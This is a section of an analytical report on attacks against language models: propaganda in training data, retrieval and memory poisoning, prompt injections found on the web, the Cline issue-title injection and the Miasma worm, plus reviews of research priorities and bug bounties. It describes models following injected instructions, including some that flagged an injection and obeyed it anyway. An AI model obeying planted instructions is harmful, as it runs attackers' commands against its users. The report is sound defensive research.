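*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, disputes the size of the effect. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those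 used the link to support a false claim.

Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* therefore attributes them to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. This pattern is good evidence against a broad effect through training, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation because, as the paper acknowledges, a propagandist can fill a void on purpose. In the laboratory, too, planted documents changed only the answers to questions they matched. The study was also small, with 13 prompts, all in English.

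The best evidence for the training-data route came a year later from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates disinformation. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl contains material from the Pravda network, the Russian broadcaster RT and Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. A major open-weights model could in some cases reproduce such material almost word for word.

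This indicates that the text reached a model's weights, which goes beyond an attempt. It doesn't show that the model gives false answers to ordinary questions. A model can reproduce a speech without stating its claims as fact in other answers, and researchers extract memorised text with prompts designed for that purpose. The model may also have learned a passage from the original article, because the Pravda sites mostly republish other people's work.

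Propaganda can also arrive through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the Finnish company CheckFirst found links to the network in Wikipedia articles. A developer who blocks the Pravda domains but trusts Wikipedia would still take in any claim that an editor had copied from those domains.

Some developers do block those domains. The makers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) says they also filtered Russian-language text on certain subjects because Russian law suppresses other views on them. How much Pravda text a model learns from depends on its developer, so a finding about one open model can't be applied to the rest.

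### Manipulated search answers and memories

A technology reporter spent 20 minutes writing a fake ranking of tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the reporter in first place. The page cited a championship that doesn't exist. Less than a day later, leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini, were repeating the ranking.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the reporter's account, but the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search, which would make this a case of retrieval poisoning despite the title. They used the page within 24 hours, and no developer crawls a page, trains a model on it and releases the model that quickly. The attack was easy because hardly anybody else had written about the subject, so it is weak evidence of what would happen with questions on which many good pages compete.

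Companies are also trying to influence what assistants remember about them. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on business websites that, when clicked, open the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind among links in email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies, which were real businesses in fields such as health, finance and law. One sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to publicly available tools advertised as helping websites "build presence in AI memory".

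These are attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many assistants stored the notes or changed their recommendations. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The prompt enters as the user's own message, so the assistant has no untrusted document to screen.

### Hidden instructions on the public web

Two groups have searched Common Crawl for web pages that contain instructions to AI systems. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They then checked the matches, because many came from articles and tutorials about prompt injection.

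They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million pages. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. The table shows the writers' apparent goals, and some injections count under more than one.

| Apparent goal | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
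| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most attacks seen outside the laboratory are part of a dispute between website owners and the companies that copy their pages. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed about 80 per cent of the injections on their own pages. The most common wording is an instruction to return random numbers. Theft was very rare, but the 157 injections that tried to run destructive commands could do serious harm if an agent with the necessary permissions obeyed one.

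Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was highest when software had reduced the page to plain text, which removes the clues that an instruction was hidden. In that format it was 3.9 per cent overall and 8 per cent for small models. In six cases a model flagged the injection and followed it anyway.

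These rates are far below those in the laboratory tests of injections, partly because most of the instructions are crude and their writers didn't refine them against a particular model. The models may also never have received some of the injections, because many sit in headers or comments, which software normally discards when it extracts plain text. Very long pages also overflowed some models' contexts, and failing to produce a summary for that reason doesn't count as resisting an attack.

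Google reported a similar scan in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to win recommendations for a business, and pages designed to trap AI visitors in an endless stream of text. It also found a few attempts to steal data and several to delete files, mostly by individuals who seemed to be experimenting. The number of malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute figures, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand.

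Both scans miss the same kinds of injection. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and a search for known phrases misses instructions in unusual wording. A website can also show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents.

### The GitHub issue title

The clearest case of damage from prompt injection involves Cline, an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025 its developers set up a Claude model to sort issues, the bug reports that anyone with a GitHub account can submit. The software pasted each issue's title into the model's prompt, and the model could run commands on the machine it was using. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands on that machine.

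The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. He got no substantive reply until he published it on 9 February, according to Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*. By then somebody else had copied his idea. The main events were:

1. On 28 January an unknown person opened an issue whose title told the model to install a program. The wording came from tests that Khan had run in a publicly visible copy of the project.
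2. The program apparently tampered with stored files that Cline's nightly release process reused. That process had access to the passwords, or tokens, for publishing new versions.
3. On 9 February, within half an hour of Khan's publication, Cline removed the automated sorting and began replacing its tokens. It deleted the wrong one for npm, the service that distributes the command-line version.
4. On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish an altered version, which also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. Cline replaced it about eight hours later.

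The link between the issue title and the stolen token is an inference, though a strong one. Khan had seen release runs fail between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of this kind of tampering. On 10 February he received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to hold working tokens. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the deleted issue from a public archive and traced the same account to a test project where another company invites people to look for flaws. He concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a demonstration.

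LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats the usual figure, which comes from the security company StepSecurity's count of about 4,000 downloads. Some of those may have been automated or repeat installations, so fewer people were probably affected. Cline says that nobody's data was stolen, but the token could equally have been used to distribute a program that stole passwords.

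Under this report's rule, the issue title was an input attack because it was certain to reach the model. In Khan's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the injected instructions every time, whereas the figures for Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment showed no successful injections. The models differ, but the position of the text probably mattered too, because Cline's software put the stranger's words inside the task description, where genuine instructions normally appear. The damage also depended on an ordinary mistake in handling tokens, and a model limited to reading and labelling issues could not have started the chain of events.

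### A worm that mostly needed no deception

Miasma is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It steals passwords and access tokens from developers' computers, then uses them to copy itself into any code project the victim can change. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes how, on 3 June 2026, the worm began adding files to GitHub projects so that AI coding tools would launch it. It altered five of one developer's projects within 49 seconds.

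Each infected project contained the malicious program and five ways of starting it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI can run a command when a session begins, and Visual Studio Code can run one when the user opens a folder. The worm added its command to the settings files for these features and also replaced the project's test command. In these four cases, conventional software started the worm without any decision by a language model.

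The fifth method, unlike the others, was prompt injection, because it worked only if the model followed an instruction. The worm added a standing instruction for the coding tool Cursor that told the agent to run the program as part of setting up the project.

The attack spread across many projects. On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's projects, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the worm targets the assistant*. On 11 June, SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* counted 123 projects under 56 accounts that still carried the malicious program. These figures count infected projects and don't show how often, if ever, a Cursor agent followed the instruction.

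News coverage often describes malware attacks of this kind as poisoning. Open Source For You's *Cyber Worm “Miasma” Poisons GitHub, Open-Source Ecosystem And AI Coding Tools* (2026) uses the word in its headline, although the worm altered no training data. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* likewise gives malware found in a popular model's download files as its first evidence that the threat is real. The label affects the choice of defence. A developer can block three of Miasma's five triggers by refusing to let a newly downloaded project run commands automatically, and a fourth by checking the project's test command before running it. Cleaner training data or a model better at resisting malicious instructions would not block any of these four.

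### Why confirmed backdoors are so rare

Confirmed effects of training-data attacks on models are scarce, even in lists compiled to record them. Lakera, a security company, cites a January 2025 case in which hidden prompts in code on GitHub reportedly entered a DeepSeek-based model through training. To confirm this, someone would need to reproduce the planted behaviour with the model's search tool switched off. Vectra AI checked surveys and analysts' reports and found no figure for how often data poisoning occurs.

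The number of cases that become public depends on more than the number of attacks:

confirmed cases = attempts × P(success) × P(someone notices) × P(someone finds the cause)

The last two probabilities differ greatly between injections and backdoors. An injected agent usually does something visible, such as installing a program its user never asked for, and the injected text may still be in the logs. A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, and even then the result may look like an ordinary mistake. The training example that caused it is among billions of pages that outsiders can't inspect.

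Suppose that 20 attacks of each type have succeeded, and that the public learns of any given injection with a probability of 50 per cent and of any given backdoor with a probability of 2 per cent. These numbers are invented. The chances of hearing about none of the 20 are then:

injections: 0.5^20 ≈ 0.000001

backdoors: 0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

Under these assumptions, someone would almost certainly report at least one injection, but probably no one would report a backdoor. The shortage of confirmed backdoors is therefore weak evidence that few people have tried to plant them, and it is not evidence that many have. An attacker who wants quick results has easier options than planting a backdoor, as the hot-dog page showed.

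The bias is smaller for poison that has no trigger. If training had taught a popular chatbot a strong and obvious falsehood about the war in Ukraine, thousands of users could run into it and researchers could test for it. The weak results for Pravda are therefore more informative than the lack of reported backdoors.

Injections can go unnoticed too. The attacker in the Cline case closed the issue and changed its title to "user error" about five minutes after opening it. If the altered version had quietly copied files instead of installing a well-known program, it might have lasted much longer than eight hours. False facts planted for retrieval are even harder to count. The hot-dog page contained no instructions to an AI system, so a search for phrases like those Khodayari and colleagues used would have missed it.

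## What paper counts and practitioner surveys show about research priorities

Writers on AI security often claim that researchers have focused on what people type into language models and neglected retrieved documents and training data. The result of checking this claim depends a good deal on which papers are collected and how they are sorted.

### An audit of 932 papers

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to list the attacks in each of 932 papers on attacks against language models, dating from 2023 to the first half of 2026. They then merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 distinct attacks. One method of generating jailbreaks had appeared under 29 names in 376 papers.

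Jailbreaks appeared in 712 of the papers and prompt injection in 192. Fewer papers covered the extraction of private information (55), attempts to overload or stall a system (49) or interference with how a model picks its next token (44). A paper could count in more than one category.

Altogether, 863 papers (93 per cent) contained at least one attack that works at inference. This is not evidence that nearly all research is about inputs, because Iyer and colleagues wanted only inference-time attacks and told Gemini to reject techniques that act during training. They also counted every attack a paper referred to, so a paper on backdoors that used a known jailbreak for comparison could be among the 863. Gemini still picked up 414 types of training attack, which the researchers set aside. That number is probably an undercount because of the instruction to reject them.

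The audit is much better evidence about priorities within input research. Papers with jailbreaks outnumbered papers with prompt injection by almost four to one, but the balance has started to shift. Attacks meant to bypass safety training fell from 92 per cent of the distinct attacks in late 2023 to 74 per cent in early 2026, while attacks that take over a system or its tools rose from 5 to 16 per cent.

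The audit has no main category specifically for retrieval, so its totals don't show how many of the 192 papers on prompt injection involved retrieval.

### How papers get into the collection

All 932 papers came from the *LLM Security Database*, an online research index kept by Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software for language-model applications. Its labels for attack types include poisoning as well as jailbreaks and injection, so a researcher could count papers on all three in the same collection.

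Promptfoo's database had 985 entries by September 2026. It files 610 of them, or 62 per cent, under the "prompt layer", which covers research on how systems handle prompts. Filtering for retrieval-augmented generation returns 99, or 10 per cent. These figures fit the claim that inputs get most of the attention, but they are rough. The two groups may overlap, and some entries aren't about attacks, such as one on models that refuse harmless requests.

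A bigger problem is that nobody outside the company knows how it chooses papers. People review each entry before it goes online, but Iyer and colleagues found no formal criteria for inclusion. When they checked the database against the references of an independent survey of attacks on AI agents, it contained eight of the 26 papers that should have qualified.

If the database favours popular subjects, the figures probably overstate how neglected the less popular ones are, though Iyer and colleagues argue that the figures understate it. As an invented example, suppose researchers had written 1,000 papers on jailbreaks and 500 on poisoning, and a database included 80 per cent of the jailbreak papers but only 20 per cent of the poisoning papers. It would hold 800 papers on jailbreaks and 100 on poisoning, a ratio of eight to one when the true ratio is two to one.

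### The backdoor literature

Research on poisoning is much older than chatbots and became common in the late 2010s. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reviewed more than 80 papers, nearly all on classifiers such as spam filters and image recognisers.

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) counts by year every paper that proposed a defence against backdoors at nine leading security and AI conferences. The count starts in 2018 because the first well-known backdoor attacks on neural networks appeared in 2017.

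| Year | Backdoor defences at nine conferences | Without NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 3 | 2 |
| 2020 | 3 | 3 |
| 2021 | 15 | 11 |
| 2022 | 24 | 14 |
| 2023 | 51 | 34 |
| 2024 | 48 | 36 |
| 2025 | 36 | 36 |

The fall in 2025 is misleading because the researchers made their count before that year's NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The number held steady at the other eight conferences. The total of 181 papers also excludes papers that only presented an attack and papers published outside these nine conferences, so the full literature on backdoors must be considerably larger. Researchers therefore do not appear to have ignored attacks on training.

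Most of this work offers little evidence about language models, though. Over 73 per cent of the defences were tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. A method that finds an odd patch of pixels in an image may not help against a false claim in a blog comment. Nearly 60 per cent of the defences work on models that are already trained, and fewer than 5 per cent clean the data before training, which a language model developer would need to do with text from the web.

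### What leading conferences published

A smaller review, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), allows a more even comparison because it used the same conferences and dates for every kind of attack. It collected 72 papers that used or tested language models in security research, published in 2023 and 2024 at four security conferences and four software engineering conferences.

Many of the 72 papers used language models as tools, for example to find flaws in software, but 24 dealt with the security of the models themselves. Judging by their titles, about six of those 24 were on jailbreaks or prompt injection and about five were on backdoors or poisoning, a difference that reclassifying a single paper could erase. None of the 24 titles mentions retrieval-augmented generation.

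This result differs greatly from Promptfoo's figures, and the choice of papers may explain much of the gap. Promptfoo draws on papers that researchers post online themselves, and a jailbreak paper can go up within weeks of a new model's release. Conferences accept far fewer papers and take months to review them. The eight conferences also don't include the main AI conferences, where many papers on both subjects appear.

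Evertz and colleagues looked for nine common mistakes in research methods rather than counting attacks. One was training a model on internet text without checking whether anyone had tampered with it. They found it in three papers and thought it likely in another 17. None of the 20 papers discussed the risk.

Security researchers acknowledged only 15.7 per cent of the cases across all nine mistakes, so their silence about poisoning doesn't necessarily mean they don't take it seriously. The most common mistake was failing to say exactly which version of a model they had used. It affected 62 papers at least in part, and the researchers didn't mention it in any of them.

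### A narrower claim

Few researchers studied attacks on retrieved content until recently, but the subject has grown quickly since PoisonedRAG appeared in 2024. By 2026, at least two surveys had covered it, one by Tran and colleagues and one by Xu, Zhang and colleagues.

The claim that research has concentrated on inputs is partly right. People who study language models have probably written more about jailbreaks than about poisoned training data or planted documents, though none of these paper counts directly compares input, retrieval and training attacks. The claim is wrong for machine-learning security in general, where research on poisoning and backdoors goes back many years and fills hundreds of papers. Research on poisoning the enormous text collections that language models learn from has been scarce. The pretraining experiments by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, date only from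 2024.

The term "inputs" also covers both jailbreaks, in which a user seeks forbidden answers, and prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content such as an email. These threats are very different. Someone who runs an email assistant has more reason to worry about prompt injection, but research has focused heavily on jailbreaks.

### What practitioners worried about in 2022

Surveys of people who build AI systems give a different view of priorities. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, mostly in Europe and the United States. The survey described several attacks without naming them and asked how relevant each was to the respondent's work. Respondents could choose "irrelevant", "not very relevant", "relevant" or "very relevant", or say that they didn't know or didn't understand.

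The researchers converted the answers to numbers, with higher numbers for greater relevance. They also gave a number to replies without a rating, so an average depends partly on how many people had no opinion. The scores are therefore useful for comparing attacks, but a score such as 2 doesn't correspond neatly to one of the four answers. The researchers also added an invented threat, in which training data deletes the finished model, to see whether people would worry about any threat they were shown.

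| Attack | All respondents (139) | Had studied attacks on machine learning (40) | Had not (99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.37 | 2.88 | 2.17 |
| Evasion | 1.99 | 2.65 | 1.73 |
| Backdoor | 1.76 | 2.38 | 1.51 |
| Invented threat | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

Poisoning scored higher than evasion, but the result is less certain than the averages suggest. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.05). All respondents also answered the question about poisoning first, and Grosse and colleagues suspect that fatigue lowered the scores for later attacks. The gap between poisoning and evasion was about half as large among respondents who had studied such attacks as among the rest.

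Better evidence comes from an open question that the survey asked before describing any attack. When asked about their most pressing security problems, seven people named poisoning and three named evasion. The order of the questions can't explain this result, and it agrees with an earlier study by Kumar and colleagues, who interviewed 28 organisations and found that they feared poisoning most. But these were only ten replies out of 139, and conventional security problems, such as controlling who has access to a system, came up 35 times.

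Few respondents had seen evasion or poisoning attacks. Three described cases of evasion, two of which may have been accidents involving self-driving vehicles, and two described poisoning. In one poisoning case, a partner company's employees were supposed to label training data but stalled or sabotaged the work because they felt threatened by automation.

Respondents who dismissed poisoning most often argued that outsiders could not reach their training data. That was reasonable for a hospital that trained a model on its own scans, but it would be a poor argument for a company whose language model learned from the open web. The questionnaire's description of evasion also fits a doctored image or a disguised spam message much better than a jailbreak. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how practitioners would rank the same dangers for a chatbot.

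### What outsiders could reach in 2023

Grosse and colleagues ran another survey, of 271 practitioners, between April and July 2023. They asked who could access the data and models, rather than what worried people, and compared the answers with the assumptions in published research.

Training data was closed to outsiders in 71.6 per cent of cases and public in 6.6 per cent. Only 4.7 per cent of respondents described a system in which an outsider could both alter the training data and submit an input containing a trigger, as most backdoor attacks require. An attacker who could send inputs but not inspect the model could carry out evasion in 34.6 per cent of cases. On these figures, about five times as many systems were open to such evasion as had public training data.

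A closed dataset can still contain poison if an attacker tampered with public material before the company collected it. Among respondents whose data was closed, 47.1 per cent used no public material, but about 17 per cent got more than half their data from public sources. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned models made by someone else, which could let an attacker compromise their systems without touching their own data.

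The survey found a mismatch between research and practice. In 13 of 17 poisoning papers and 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacker could change between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data. At most 10.7 per cent of respondents got that share of their training data from public sources. Far more companies used no public data, or used it for less than 10 per cent of their training data.

Research on input attacks, like research on training data attacks, made unrealistic assumptions. Of 11 methods for evading a model without seeing its weights, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8 per cent of survey respondents allowed outsiders a number in that range. About 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and about the same share set no limit.

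These percentages apply poorly to large language models, whose developers take much of their pretraining text from the public web. Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT because they wanted respondents who handled models or data directly. The share of data an attacker can alter also matters less if a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, as it did in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues.

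### OWASP's 2026 ranking

OWASP's list is more recent and deals specifically with applications built on language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, despite relatively few recorded incidents. SC Media reports that sensitive information disclosure ranked second and excessive agency, the risk from AI systems with too much freedom to act, ranked third.

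According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the categories closest to training and retrieval attacks each fell one place in the ranking, to fifth and ninth. Excessive agency rose the most, from sixth to third, as more companies deployed agents.

The ranking mostly reflects opinion. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that a vote among practitioners counted for about 75 per cent of it and data on 7,714 incidents for the other 25 per cent. TechFeed's figures need some caution, because it puts data poisoning fourth, while SC Media and Invicti put it fifth. According to Invicti, the vote and the incident data fully agreed only on sensitive information disclosure, so prompt injection would have ranked somewhat differently on incident data alone.

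Giving incidents more weight could place poisoning too low in the ranking, because successful poisoning is much harder to notice than prompt injection.

Practitioners surveyed in 2022 ranked poisoning above evasion, while OWASP's voters ranked prompt injection above poisoning in 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. Many of the 2022 respondents trained their own models, so they had to consider where their data came from. OWASP writes its list for people who build applications, often on another company's model. These developers can limit what an agent may do, but they can't inspect the model's training text.

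That doesn't explain the low rank for retrieval, since many of the same people choose which documents their systems search. Retrieval may rank low partly because OWASP's broad category of prompt injection also includes planted documents with hidden instructions.

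## Why researchers have studied inputs most

The paper counts and the surveys of practitioners don't cover how researchers chose their subjects, so any explanation for the emphasis on inputs, and on jailbreaks in particular, is partly guesswork. But each explanation can be checked against which papers exist and when they appeared, and some fit much better than others.

### Cost and access

Anyone with an account can try a jailbreak on a commercial model in seconds, and Young's attack on ten models cost about $2,400 in total. To study poison in pretraining, researchers have to train the models themselves. A common rule of thumb for the computing this takes is

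operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

The largest models that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion weights and used 260 billion training tokens. Training one takes about 2 × 10²² operations, or about 14,000 hours on a graphics chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs about $28,000, and nine of their 72 models were this size.

Work on poisoning clusters where training is cheap, as we would expect if cost steers research. Researchers tested most backdoor defences on collections of tiny images, on which a model can be trained quickly with a single chip. The literature on language models has a similar pattern. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists published attacks by the stage they target. The list isn't a systematic count, but it has 18 works on the various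 kinds of fine-tuning and only two on pretraining. One of those two, *Sleeper Agents*, added its backdoors to models that had already finished pretraining.

Secrecy also makes attacks on training data harder to study. He and colleagues note that large developers typically don't disclose their training data, even when they publish a model's weights, as Meta does with Llama. A researcher can demonstrate a jailbreak on the product itself, but to demonstrate that 250 documents would corrupt it, they would have to plant the documents on the web and wait for the next release. If the attack worked, it would damage a model that other people use.

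Cost explains less than it first seems to, because a university group can study pretraining on a small scale. By the same rule of thumb, the smallest model that Graf and colleagues trained would take about an hour to train on one chip. But such a group can't afford to check whether the results hold for models of commercial size.

Few people studied attacks on retrieved content before 2024, probably because few had built systems that searched documents. Cost doesn't explain this late start either, since attacks like those of Chang and colleagues cost very little and need no training run.

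### Shared tests

Someone with a new jailbreak can test it on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench and compare the results with earlier methods the same week. This should lead to many similar papers, which is consistent with Iyer and colleagues' finding that a single jailbreak method had many names.

Pretraining research has no equivalent test. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish after a trigger, Graf and colleagues measured preferences between companies, and Hu and colleagues counted malicious commands, so nobody can rank their attacks. A new researcher has to design the measurement as well as the attack.

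It is hard to say whether benchmarks made input attacks a popular subject or the popularity came first, since popular subjects also attract people willing to build benchmarks. Older work on images suggests that shared tests encourage research on whatever they measure, whether or not that is inputs. Researchers used standard image datasets such as CIFAR-10 in a great many papers on backdoors.

Shared tests can also narrow research within a subject. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, criticised the attention given to jailbreaks that a program finds by optimisation. According to its abstract, such work has a place but takes up too much of the literature, and researchers have not thought enough about whether the jailbreaks matter for safety. People can write effective hostile prompts themselves, and real attackers often spread a request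 over a conversation, which most of this research ignored.

The same talk questioned the success rates. Suppose a 2023 benchmark counts any answer to a question about illegal drugs as a successful attack, and a developer has since decided its model should answer questions about overdoses. A helpful answer about an overdose would then raise the measured success rate, even though the model did what its developer wanted.

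The abstract contains no figures, but later experiments support its point about realistic attackers. People did better than automated search in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, and Young's multi-turn attack succeeded on nearly every request to most of the models. So researchers know less about the jailbreaks people actually use than the large number of jailbreak papers suggests.

### What gets published

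The most direct evidence on academic rewards comes from Zhang's *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026). Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 systematisations of knowledge, a type of review, and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 other surveys for which Zhang could calculate a ratio, the average was 2.15 to 1.

An attack paper has less to prove than a defence paper. It needs to show only that one system fails under one set of conditions, while a defence paper has to show that a method works on many models, withstands attackers who adapt to it and doesn't make the product noticeably worse. A later paper can also overturn a defence result by breaking the defence, but an attack result still stands after somebody fixes the weakness. Companies often keep their defences private, so there is probably more defensive work than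 the published record shows.

The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. One review of attacks on models whose weights the attacker can't see cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Another, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Together, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.4 to 1, counting a paper once for each review that cites it. Leaving out the first review lowers the ratio to 1.1, and leaving out only the second raises it to 1.9.

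The difference between security and AI venues is more convincing. Among papers from security conferences and journals, 189 were on attacks and 90 on defences, while papers from AI venues were split almost evenly, with 332 on attacks and 297 on defences. All four of the leading security conferences had more papers on attacks than on defences.

Zhang considers the objection that a young field has to find its weaknesses before it can repair them. If that fully explained the gap, it should have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened between 2017 and 2022. Another objection is that many defences already exist and the hard part is getting companies to use them. Zhang agrees that this is true in some areas, but argues that it is a further reason to reward defensive work.

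None of this compares attacks on inputs with attacks on data. A new jailbreak and a new poisoning method both count as attacks, and none of the 16 reviews has poisoning or backdoors in its title. The argument about novelty extends fairly naturally to the comparison, because every new model gives jailbreakers a new target that they can test in an afternoon, while poisoning researchers have no follow-up work that easy. But this is an inference from Zhang's argument, and the paper counts don't test it.

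### Screenshots and bug bounties

A user can prove a jailbreak with a screenshot, but the public can't see a backdoor's effects until someone finds the trigger. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, note that people discussed jailbreaks and prompt injection widely on social media after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. This visibility probably helped draw people to jailbreaks, although nobody has measured how many researchers started that way.

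A related idea is that people study jailbreaks because companies pay for them through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The rules mostly contradict this. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Only 48 policies mentioned AI flaws at all, and 96 companies had no way to report any flaw. Among policies that mentioned a given attack, these are the numbers that accepted it:

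| Attack | Policies mentioning it | Policies accepting reports |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 7 | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 |

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing every one may be impossible. OpenAI's reason was that flaws in a model's behaviour are not separate faults that engineers can fix directly.

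Bounty policies also changed too late to have started the trend. Piao and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of the policies' AI-related changes came in 2023 and 2024, compared with 46 per cent of the academic papers in their sample.

Since then, three large companies have kept paying bounties for reports of prompt injection that harms other people, while poisoning has mostly disappeared from their published lists of eligible flaws. Google's (2023) rules covered manipulated training data and backdoors if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek's summary of the replacement programme, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, doesn't include training-data poisoning among the flaws that now qualify.

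Google's AI bounty programme pays for some prompt injections, although SecurityWeek reports that they are out of scope. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, the programme pays for an injection that unlocks someone's door or sends a summary of their email to an attacker. Google evidently pays for the damage, and an injection that merely produces strange text doesn't qualify. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, direct people who find harmful content to the feedback button in the product. They report that Google had paid a total of more than $430,000 for AI flaws by October 2025.

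Microsoft has made the clearest change. An earlier version of its severity table rated poisoning "critical" if the affected model served other users. On 16 September 2025, the company removed "model manipulation", its term for poisoning and similar attacks on training, from the awards in its *Copilot Bounty Program*, according to the programme's revision history. The stated purpose was to match the severity table. The programme still pays up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", which includes prompt injection. A hacking event that Microsoft held in early 2026 offered the same award for inference manipulation and listed none for model manipulation.

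| Programme | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | Out, in the user's own session | In, if it affects a victim | In, if it changes a victim's account or data |
| Google, from October 2025 | Out | In, if it causes a harmful action or data theft | Not on the reported list |
| Microsoft Copilot, October 2026 | Out, if only the attacker is affected | In, if it affects other users | No listed award since September 2025 |
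| OpenAI public safety programme, March 2026 | Out | In, if it works at least half the time | Not listed |

A company may still accept a report of a flaw it doesn't list. Microsoft may pay under a general policy, and OpenAI (2026) considers unlisted flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. Poisoning might not meet the last condition, because the remedy may be to retrain the model.

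The burden of proof would deter most outsiders from reporting poisoned training data. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) required a poisoning report to demonstrate an effect on the final model that would not have occurred without the poison. An outsider can't train a clean copy of a commercial model for comparison.

A few programmes do pay large rewards for jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its payment for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000. The programme is private and covers one kind of danger, so it may influence a small group of skilled people, but it can't explain the hundreds of academic papers on jailbreaks, which began to appear years earlier.

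### The belief that size protected models

Researchers may have left the poisoning of pretraining data unstudied because they used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which made larger datasets seem safer.

If this explanation is right, work on pretraining should have picked up once the assumption looked doubtful. Souly and colleagues published their results in 2025, and three studies followed in 2026, by Graf, Hu and Halder and their respective colleagues. The timing fits, but AI research as a whole also grew quickly in those years, and three studies are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

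Some evidence also counts against this explanation. Many older papers assumed the attacker controlled a large share of the training data, so the belief that poisoning required this didn't stop researchers from studying it. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues had already described a cheap way to control part of a web-scale dataset. The sources show that researchers held the belief, but not that anyone chose a different subject because of it.

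### Who can carry out the attack

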